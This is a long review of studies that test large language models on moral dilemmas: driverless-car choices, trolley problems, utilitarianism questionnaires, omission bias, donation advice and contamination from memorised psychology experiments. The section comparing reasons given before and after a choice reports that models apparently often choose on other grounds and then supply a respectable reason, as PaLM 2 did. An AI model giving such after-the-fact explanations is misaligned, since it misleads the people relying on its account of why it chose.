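Most of this research copies the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. One group of people dies if the car goes straight, and another dies if it swerves. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results from about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the pictures into text and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In one example, the car in Case 1 kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. In Case 2, the car hits a concrete barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. The model chooses which case is better.

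Each of Takemoto's 50,000 scenarios tests one of six preferences: for humans or pets, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit people, high or low status, and more or fewer people. About 8,300 of them set a group against a larger one. The scenarios also vary whether the car has to swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The preference for saving more people is then

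number preference = P(larger group saved) − P(smaller group saved)

The average marginal component effect is the average change in a group's chance of survival when one feature changes. It runs from −1 to 1. If the other features vary at random, their effects cancel out. A model that based its choices only on protecting pedestrians would save the larger group half the time and score zero for group size.

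### More consistent than people

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) provides the broadest comparison of number preferences, covering 52 models. Since one of the two groups always survives, a score of 0.9 means that the larger group survives in 95 percent of dilemmas. The last column of the table shows this percentage for each score.

| Who chooses | Number preference | Larger group saved |
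|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | about 1.0 | about 100% |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | above 95% |
| People | 0.6 or 0.7 | 80% or 85% |
| PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |

The human row has two values because the study gives 0.6 in one place and 0.7 in another. The difference between people and the strongest models is clear with either value. It may be larger than it looks, because Takemoto's 2023 chart shows the human preference when one group has four more people, while the main figure for each model also averages over smaller differences in group size.

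Takemoto interprets strong preferences like these as a tendency towards uncompromising decisions. That may be true, but the human figure is an average over millions of people who disagree. If 80 percent of visitors always saved the larger group and 20 percent always saved the smaller one, every visitor would be as uncompromising as o1-mini, and the human score would still be 0.6. The comparison shows that the strongest models save the smaller group less often than the human population does, but it doesn't show that they care more about numbers than a typical person.

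### When the label decides

Part of the early evidence has a design flaw. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that Takemoto's program put the larger group under the same label in 75 percent of the number dilemmas. A model that always answered with one label would therefore score either −0.5 or 0.5, and 0.5 is not far below the human score.

The flaw can't explain the results for GPT-4 or o1-mini, since a tendency to choose one label produces a score of 0.5 at most. To score 0.9, a model has to respond to something in the scenario itself. But the flaw may explain PaLM 2's apparent preference for saving fewer people. The label that usually went with the smaller group also usually went with humans rather than pets, women rather than men, and people of lower rather than higher status. PaLM 2 favoured all of these, as it would if it simply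 tended to choose that label.

PaLM 2's explanations fit this reading. When Takemoto asked why it had sacrificed the larger group, it often answered, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." It gave the same reason in dilemmas where the groups were the same size.

Oh and Demberg also changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 then chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its measured preferences reversed. When Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios with balanced labels, some small models chose almost at random. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, still had fairly consistent preferences, though many differed from those in the 2023 study. Llama 3.1 70B changed 20 percent of its answers when the labels became letters and 37 percent when "Case 2" came before "Case 1". Those percentages cover every type of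 dilemma, including choices between a man and a woman, where there may be little reason to prefer either, so choices between five people and one could well be less affected by these changes.

### Distance from people is a different measure

In the largest study in this series, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that larger models' preferences are closer to people's. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21 percent, and size explains half of the variation between models. Reasoning models are also closer to people than other models are, and the difference is greater among small models.

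The distance combines nine preferences, the six above plus those for swerving, for pedestrians and for people who obey the law. Takemoto subtracts the human score from the model's score on each one, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The result doesn't show whether a model's preferences are stronger or weaker than people's. Suppose the human number preference is 0.65 and two models match people on the other eight preferences. One model always saves the larger group and scores 1.0, while the other saves it in 65 percent of dilemmas and scores 0.3. Both are 0.35 away from people.

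A model could also match people's choices more closely by saving the larger group less often. So the scaling result does not show that larger models give more weight to numbers, and high "alignment" with people does not mean that a model saves as many lives as possible. The separate number preference is the relevant figure for that.

### Reasons before the choice and reasons after it

If a model saves five people rather than one, it may have chosen them for a reason other than their number, such as their age. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, therefore collected the models' explanations as well as their choices. They gave 85 models 640 driverless-car dilemmas with one to five people in each group. The groups also differed in age, sex, fitness or social status, so a model might have to choose between one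 doctor and five criminals.

The model explained its reasons before choosing in one version and after choosing in the other. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the explanations into sixteen types. Eight were consequentialist (appealing to outcomes), including saving the greatest number of lives. The other eight were deontological (appealing to duties, rights or rules), including treating everybody as morally equal.

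Samway and colleagues report the balance between these two families, not a separate percentage for the number of lives. The percentages below are calculated from that balance and assume that every reason belongs to one of the two families. The other score measures choices between unequal groups, from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger).

| | Reasons first | Choice first |
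|---|---|---|
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Share of reasons that appeal to outcomes | about 53% | about 62% |

Models that wrote their reasons before choosing saved the larger group more often, even though they appealed to outcomes less. The abstract describes reasoning before the choice as mainly deontological, but the average over all models leans slightly the other way. The way the study classifies reasons probably explains the higher rate of saving the larger group. It counts "Every life has equal value" as deontological, though that reason leads naturally to saving five people instead of one. Models that cited equality more often also saved the larger group more often, as did models that cited the number of lives. But equality doesn't have to lead to that choice, since Taurek also valued each person equally and would have flipped a coin.

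Both correlations were stronger when models gave their reasons before choosing. Reasons given afterward were a poorer guide to the choice, as one would expect if models often choose on other grounds and then supply a respectable reason. PaLM 2 is an extreme example.

Group sizes did affect the models' explanations, which referred to outcomes more when the groups were unequal than when they were equal. The pattern held for every model, and the difference was greater in more capable ones. This is reasonable evidence that models detect the numbers and treat them as relevant.

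In Raiyan's donation experiment, by contrast, telling models to think step by step increased their preference for Rokia, but the answer format put the donation before the reasoning. Samway and colleagues required the reasoning first and showed both groups in the same prompt.

Training a model to reason had the largest effect on weak models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 scored 0.87. DeepSeek V3 already scored 0.94, and R1 scored 0.96.

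### Pulling a lever and pushing a stranger

The older trolley problem usually keeps the numbers at five and one, and varies how the one person dies. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger in front of it.

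Models' answers to both versions depend heavily on wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. The original prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also tried describing the scenario instead of naming it, and asking whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the number of "yes" answers out of a hundred for each wording.

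| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Push: original | Push: described | Push: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

With the original wording, 69 percent of GPT-4o's answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict, and the rest were split fairly evenly between yes and no. This can make the model seem reluctant to sacrifice one person for five. With either of the other wordings, it almost always endorsed pulling the lever.

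Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, "Should I". But the version that described the dilemma instead of naming it kept that phrase and still produced 100 percent agreement, so the request alone cannot explain the refusals. They seem to require both the request and the dilemma's famous name, which is one reason to examine what models do when they recognise a test.

Himmelreich counts a "yes" to any of these questions as utilitarian, though the questions differ in meaning. A utilitarian thinks the bystander *must* pull the lever. Many other people would also call pulling permissible, but they think the bystander does nothing wrong by refusing. The 99 percent therefore shows that GPT-4o accepts the sacrifice, while the answers to the described version are better evidence that the model recommends it.

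GPT-4o mini's answers deserve little weight because they were still "yes" to pulling the lever when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The share of GPT-4o's answers in favor of pulling the lever fell from 30 percent on 5 March 2026 to 14 percent on 14 March, although neither the prompt nor the listed model version had changed.

GPT-4o never pushed the stranger, however the dilemma was worded. The same numbers of lives are at stake in both dilemmas, so the fall from 100 percent to zero must come from how the one person dies. Newer models also treat the two kinds of dilemma differently. All ten models in the benchmark *CORDA* (2026) pulled the lever in more than 90 percent of runs. But models let five patients die rather than kill one healthy patient to save them, and in medical dilemmas they frequently disobeyed explicit instructions to minimise total harm when obeying meant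 causing harm directly.

In individual answers reported in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B approved of pulling the lever on the grounds that it minimises the loss of life, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected pushing the stranger on the grounds that it uses the stranger as a mere means. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven of eight models endorsed pulling the lever and that models attached moral significance to physical force and intention.

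A refusal to push is therefore poor evidence of scope insensitivity. A model might give five deaths exactly five times the weight of one and still follow a rule against killing. Or it might be more inclined to let people die than to cause a death, which is known as omission bias. This is less of a problem in driverless-car dilemmas because somebody dies whatever the car does, and because researchers can design the scenarios so that swerving is equally likely to favour either group.

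### Raising the stakes without adding people

Some studies raise the stakes of a dilemma without changing the number of people. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea that people follow simple rules when little is at stake and think harder about consequences when the stakes are high. In its scenario, a doctor had ten patients in line, and the patient at the front was never the most seriously ill. Symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. Three models and 100 people, 50 for each version, rated two options from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

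| | First in line: low stakes | First in line: high stakes | Someone else: low stakes | Someone else: high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

People became much more willing to break the queue when the illnesses were worse. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction, but when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always chose the person at the front. The differences for the other two models were not statistically significant, and GPT-3.5 often declined to give a rating.

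In a second story, a stranger offers a man either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. The hundredfold increase raised people's acceptance of the deal from 4.4 to 5.3 and GPT-4's from 3.3 to 3.8. Mixtral's rose from 3.5 to 5.1, so a model's answers could change with the stakes in one story but not in the other.

These models are now several generations old, and the study is useful mainly for the distinction it draws. It always used ten patients and ten neighbours, so it tested sensitivity to the severity of an illness or the size of a payment, and a model could pass even if it treated a thousand deaths the same as ten.

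Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, show that emphasis alone can change a model's choice. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, and then rewrote each dilemma without changing the number of people. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance by adding that it would prevent greater loss of life. Another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or other close relations. Most of the shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

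On average, models responded most to the stated benefit. The 132 people in a smaller survey responded least to it, shifting by 8 points, compared with about 10 for vivid suffering and 12 for close relations. The models' response matters for any test that raises the number of victims, because a prompt about a thousand deaths tends to emphasize the loss of life more than a prompt about five. That extra emphasis could explain a change in the model's choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the numeral.

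### Finding the number at which a choice changes

Nearly all of these dilemmas use very small numbers. The Moral Machine adds at most four people to one side, Samway and colleagues use at most five against one, and the trolley problem rarely involves more. Each prompt also presents both groups together, which makes the numbers easier to evaluate than in an appeal that presents one group alone. As with the choices in *Utility Engineering*, always saving five people instead of one shows that a model can count and prefers more survivors, but not that its concern grows in proportion to the number of people.

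*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports a virtual-reality driving experiment in which people could save a group of two to seven pedestrians by sacrificing the character they were playing. About 95 percent of decisions fit a rule in which each participant accepts the sacrifice once the group reaches a certain size. For the participants as a whole, the best estimate of this threshold was between four and five pedestrians.

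Some prompts for models cover a wider range of numbers. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) includes a set in which the model must choose between a USB drive of unique research and one person, and later between the drive and a thousand people. But the drive's contents also change, from research that could save many lives to the only copy of an AI that could solve any problem humanity could solve together. If a model saved the one person but not the thousand, the drive's greater value could be the reason.

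The footbridge dilemma would be a better starting point. Researchers could keep the stranger and raise the number of people on the track from five to 50, 500 and five million. Wu and colleagues describe a moral theory, threshold deontology, that predicts a switch because it holds that people should obey the rule against killing only until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. The number at which a model agreed to push would measure how strongly it holds the rule. It wouldn't show how the model's concern grows with the number of lives, because a strong rule and concern that grows slowly would both raise the number needed for the model to push.

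A choice between two rescues avoids that problem. Suppose a car can take one route that certainly spares five people, or another that has some chance of sparing 1,000 others and otherwise spares nobody. Researchers would lower that chance until the model switches to the route that spares the five.

| How value grows with lives saved | Chance at which the model should switch |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 0.5% |
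| As the square root of the number | about 7% |
| Not at all beyond five | 100% |

None of the three types of model favors five people over 1,000 when both rescues are certain. Their choices differ only when the chance of saving the 1,000 falls. A model that gives extra weight to certainty would also switch to the five early and look less sensitive to numbers than it is, so a second version should make both routes uncertain. If the first route had a 50 percent chance of sparing the five, each threshold in the table would halve.

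## Stated principles and advice about giving

Models' reluctance to push the stranger in front of the trolley fits the principles they state on questionnaires. Most models reject harming some people to save others, and many agree that people should make sacrifices to help strangers. These answers are weak evidence of how a model would divide money between one victim and many, and there is little direct evidence on how chatbots advise donors.

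### Agreeing with impartial beneficence

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave fifteen models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (Kahane and colleagues, 2018). Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, the view that people should promote the greater good even when this requires personal sacrifice. One is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could go to causes that provide effective help. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

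The human scores come from 282 people in the 2018 study, who averaged slightly below the neutral point of 4 on both parts. The 15,420 people in a later Latin American study also averaged below 4 (3.88 and 3.38). The table pairs models from the same developer, with the smaller or older one first. A dash means the model's answers were too inconsistent to use.

| Models | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
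|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 4.78, 3.64 | 3.03, 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.82, 3.15 | 1.65, 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus | 4.43, 3.13 | 2.12, 2.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 5.49, 4.01 | –, 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | 5.58, 4.21 | 3.22, 2.11 |
| Yi 6B, Yi 34B | 5.37, 4.63 | 3.72, – |
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Ten of the fourteen models with usable scores for impartial beneficence endorsed it significantly more than people did, and nine of eleven accepted instrumental harm significantly less than people did.

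Marraffini and colleagues exaggerate when they conclude that most models "strongly" endorse impartial beneficence, since only six averaged 5 or more, the level of slight agreement. In every pair in the table, the second model agreed less than the first. GPT-4's score matched people's almost exactly, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than people. These models are all at least two years old, and if the trend continued, current models may endorse impartial giving no more than people do.

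The scores are fairly robust to wording. Each model answered every statement ten times under each of six sets of instructions, some of which reversed the scale. If a model always picked the same option, its scores would vary widely and average near the middle. Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of the thirty averages because the answers were this inconsistent. The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence, because each model's 300 answers on beneficence concern only five statements. But nine of the models also rated 90 new statements, with similar averages.

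### From principle to gift

The statement about unneeded money concerns whether to give, not which cause should receive the gift or how many people it should help. A model that gives $5 to every appeal, whether for one child or three million, therefore follows the statement.

Two models took both this questionnaire and Raiyan's donation test. Llama 3 8B agreed with impartial beneficence and gave the full $5 to every appeal, while Llama 3 70B was neutral and favoured named children. Two models are too few to establish that stronger agreement goes with more impartial giving, though these two seem to fit that pattern. A habit of choosing the largest sum would explain Llama 3 8B's gifts equally well.

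An early experiment, reported in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), tested whether prompting models to prioritise different moral values changed how much they donated. Models donated 39 percent less when prompted to prioritise avoiding harm than when prompted to prioritise loyalty, though one might have expected concern about harm to increase donations.

Other results also give reason to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers predict its gifts. Models can describe the identifiable victim effect without correcting for it, and they don't write better essays when an outcome they prefer is at stake.

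### Advice that favours doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models either advised somebody or emulated a person's decision. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

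Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group. One was about saving water in a drought, and another was about donating to people in greater need. On these nine dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people.

The other thirteen set costs and benefits against moral rules, for instance over whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these, the models usually preferred inaction to action, and this omission bias was stronger than people's. Dolan reports that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules doesn't fully explain the bias.

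The models' altruism and inaction may be connected. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports on questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. All of the models' extra altruism on these questions therefore came from cases where the altruistic choice was to do nothing.

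Donating usually requires action. If the same pattern holds for charity, a model might be no more generous than a person when asked whether to start a monthly gift to a famine appeal, yet almost always advise against cancelling an existing one. The famine and the number of victims would be the same in both cases.

Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings exposed a bias of 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the models, compared with 4.6 in people. A model with a strong enough bias could answer "no" both to "Should I donate this money?" and to "Should I keep it?"

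This is a problem for any test that asks a model to vote yes or no on funding a programme that saves a stated number of lives. A model that leans towards "no" would seem to require more lives than it really does, unless researchers also ask whether to reject the programme. Models can also lean towards "yes", as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Alexander and Kling's water survey, where it voted yes every time.

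In a final experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the pretrained version and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

### Saying no twice

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios and eight models. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in one version and lets the friend kill it in the other, so it can't be following a consistent view of what is best for the deer.

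The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower shares in each of the three families tested. In Llama 3.1, for example, the share fell from 49 percent at 8 billion parameters to 11 percent at 70 billion. Gemini was less consistent than its low figure suggests, because it answered "yes" to both versions in another 23 percent of pairs, which is just as inconsistent as answering "no" to both.

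These rates probably overstate how often models would do this in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. The average rate was about 30 percent in these scenarios and 17 percent in a random sample of the full set. Answering "no" always meant inaction, so the test can't separate omission bias from the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The test also had no human participants.

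Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. On average, models gave double "no" answers less often when they first stated the relevant moral principle in one sentence and then applied it, or when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Such answers became more common when models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, perhaps because they had already committed to inaction. This is modest evidence that stating a principle can make a model's decisions more consistent, though both successful methods also produced more double "yes" answers.

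### Why generosity isn't sensitivity to numbers

A collective action problem measures how much a model would have somebody give up for others. Sensitivity to numbers is how much the model's choice changes when the same sacrifice would help more people. A model can score highly on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a donor with $100 asks about two charities, one that helps one person for every $10 and another that helps one person for every $1.

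| Advice | First charity | Second charity | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $80, split equally | $40 | $40 | 44 |
| Give $50, all to the second | $0 | $50 | 50 |

The first adviser is more altruistic, but the second adviser's donor helps more people with less money. A test that recorded only the total donation would rank the first adviser higher, which is the wrong order if what matters is the number of people helped.

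Generous models reach the limit of a small budget sooner, so the finding that models are more altruistic than people is a reason to test them with larger budgets or make them choose between causes. The finding does not show whether they would spend those budgets where more people benefit.

### What is known about donation advice

Raiyan planned to test advice directly, by asking the model what somebody else should give and by giving it the role of an adviser. But neither the main results nor the breakdown by temperature separates the model's advice from its own donations.

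Few such answers may exist, because Experiment 1 has enough usable answers for only about two of the nine planned combinations of role and question. The data Raiyan has released should show which combinations the models answered.

The other nine experiments all told the model to answer as a person would, so they show how models imitate donors more than how models would advise them. A model might predict that a typical person would give more to Rokia but still advise that person to support the wider famine appeal, or it might carry the same preference into its advice. The published results can't show which.

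The closest evidence comes from Lukk's division of money among named claimants, the household advice in the water survey, and the study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice. None of these shows whether a chatbot would recommend a charity that helps a hundred people over one that helps ten but has a more moving story.

Research on animals has a similar gap. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, used 50 questions from ANIMA, a benchmark on animal welfare. Each question has two prewritten answers, one that favours the animals and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. Two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, each assigned a higher probability to the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions.

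The two answers to each question differ in their stance on welfare, so a model could score almost perfectly and still treat ten hens and ten million hens alike. Zhou and Ackerman's forced choices provide better evidence of how models respond to the number of animals. In those, every model preferred saving more animals of the same species.

Brazilek and Dunn's method could measure this response more directly. Researchers could write one question about paying for nets over oil ponds, change only the number of birds from 2,000 to 200,000, and measure how much the probability of the answer in favour of the nets increases. The test would also work on base models, because the model only has to assign probabilities to ready-made answers.

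## Whether models recognise the classic experiments

Language models are trained on so much text that it almost certainly includes descriptions of the Rokia experiment and its result. The presence of a test, or of descriptions of its results, in a model's training data is called contamination. It lets a model reproduce a memorised answer to a mathematics problem instead of working it out, and a model given a psychology experiment can already have learned how people are supposed to behave in it. The models Raiyan tested certainly seem to have learned about the identifiable victim effect, since 94.5 percent of their answers indicated familiarity with it when a question named it.

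### Three explanations for the same gift

Suppose a model gives $5 to Rokia and $3 in response to the famine statistics. It might generally favour individuals whom an appeal describes, in which case it would probably also favour a grant application that opens with a patient's story.

Alternatively, the model might be reproducing a memorised finding, because the letter about Rokia resembles training text that included the result. The preference could then disappear when the story is unfamiliar.

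The model might instead be role-playing. If the prompt tells it to answer as a person would, it may give the amount it predicts a person would give. It might divide money quite differently when working as a grant evaluator.

These explanations can combine, since a model that plays a participant may use a remembered finding to decide what participants do. The 2007 experiment found a large effect, but Maier, Wong and Feldman's much larger replication found almost none. A model that predicted real donors accurately would therefore give about as much in response to the statistics as to Rokia, while one that relied on the famous result would give Rokia much more. A large gap is some evidence that the model is relying on the 2007 result, though a general tendency could also produce it.

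### A famous letter and an instruction to act

Models may recognise both appeals, because Raiyan adapted them from the 2007 materials. The other four versions of the named-child appeal change the child's name, age and country, and two of them describe boys. But one of the new names, Moussa, is also the name of the second child in Västfjäll and colleagues' experiments, so not all of these versions are unfamiliar. An easy first check would be to use Raiyan's released data to compare gifts to Rokia with gifts to Ibrahim or Fatou.

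The prompts in Experiments 2 to 10 also gave every model a hint about the test by calling the model a participant in "a behavioral economics study". They asked it to imitate a human by answering "naturally and honestly as a person would". Raiyan doesn't report separate results for prompts without this role.

The effect of telling a model to act as a human is hard to predict. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 well-known human studies on ten models and scored from 0 to 1 how well models and people agreed on whether each effect exists. The instruction lowered the average score by only 0.009, but GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.35 to 0.39. In Raiyan's Experiment 1, the larger of these two models strongly favoured the named child, while the smaller one did not. Running the same appeals without the role would show how much of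 that difference is due to the role.

### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes Joy Bose's benchmark PsyAgentBench, which separates some of these explanations. Each experiment has one version that names the psychological effect and another that presents the same task as routine work. Each also has a textbook version and a version with invented content, which the model is unlikely to have seen. Bose released 41,904 trials.

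One of the experiments is Solomon Asch's test of conformity. A participant says which of several lines matches another line, after a group of actors have all given the same obviously wrong answer. People go along with the group about 37 percent of the time. In the version for models, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of made-up symbols.

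The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's results when it had no assigned personality. In every row, 0 means no effect.

| Experiment | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

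The model never followed the group in the unnamed versions, but it did so 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment and used the textbook task. In some replies, it gave the correct answer and then switched to the group's. This looks much more like role-play than like giving in to pressure or misjudging the lines. However, the experiment's name includes the word "conformity", which the model might have taken as an instruction to conform.

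The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named it. It was larger in an invented scenario than in a textbook one, the opposite of what one would expect if the model were repeating the textbook result. Bose points out that the model may have learned the general idea that people respond differently to gains and losses, and applied it more freely to a new story. The comparison uses only one scenario of each kind, so it may also reflect some other difference between the two.

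Anchoring depended on whether the model already had the answer. An irrelevant number did not affect the model's estimates of real quantities, but when the quantity was invented, the model gave almost exactly that number as its estimate. This may be sensible, since the prompt contained no other information about the quantity.

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent on it. It never appeared to a meaningful degree, even when the prompt named it, so naming a famous effect is not always enough to produce it. But these prompts also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right answer easy to see.

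Llama 3.3 70B shows the clearest sign of memory. It almost never conformed without an assigned personality, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and described Llama as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, it conformed 46.2 percent of the time in the textbook task and 3.8 percent in the invented one. With the same description, GPT-OSS-120B's conformity rate fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent between the two tasks. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, since the Llama models sometimes misjudged the symbols even when no group misled them.

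None of the experiments tests the identifiable victim effect, and apart from conformity, Bose ran those in the table only on GPT-OSS-120B. The results are still relevant to the donation tests because that model had the second-largest effect in Raiyan's Experiment 1. Raiyan's role instruction mentions a behavioural economics study without naming the effect, so it falls between Bose's named and unnamed versions. Nobody has tested whether such a partial hint would lead the model to produce the expected result.

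Naming an experiment can also suppress the usual answer, as GPT-4o's refusals in Himmelreich's trolley test suggest.

### One changed word

Another way to test for memorisation is to change a familiar text slightly and see whether the model's answer changes too. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 published descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They had 374 people and four models rate the descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original descriptions or the altered ones.

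| Change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

On the original texts, the models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's (at least 0.97). Changing the texts shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, but shifted GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to people, at 1.25.

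These results show that close agreement with people on published material can be a poor guide to agreement on new material. They are weaker evidence that the models remembered the original ratings, because a careless reader would also miss the difference between "shame" and "shave". Making similar changes to unpublished scenarios would help separate memory from poor reading. Newer models may read more carefully than these four.

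A similar test would be easy with Rokia, who is desperately poor and faces a threat of severe hunger in the original letter. If she were instead comfortably off and faced no threat of hunger, there would be little reason to give her anything. A model that still gave her $5 would be responding to the general form of a charity appeal, or to this famous one in particular. Making the same change in a letter about an invented child would show which of the two it was.

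Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, disguised the trolley problem as a choice about a crashing aircraft. They also posed the original problem in two ways, asking models whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible and asking them to decide whether to divert it. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B favoured intervening in every answer to all three versions.

The fairest comparison is between the two decisions, because the question about permissibility is about something different. GPT-4o diverted the trolley every time but intervened in only 75 percent of answers about the aircraft, and Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 100 to 46 percent. We would expect these drops if a familiar story prompted a familiar answer. But the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23 went from 30 percent with the trolley to 100 percent with the aircraft, and two smaller Qwen models intervened every time in both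 scenarios. Changing the story clearly affects some models' answers, but it doesn't consistently move them away from the answer most people give to the trolley problem.

### How much do models remember?

Researchers rarely check whether their materials are in a model's training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

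Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured 21 models' knowledge of four popular questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. When the most important word in an item was hidden, the models supplied it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 79 percent. When given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, the average model produced text no closer to the original item than a general description of the trait.

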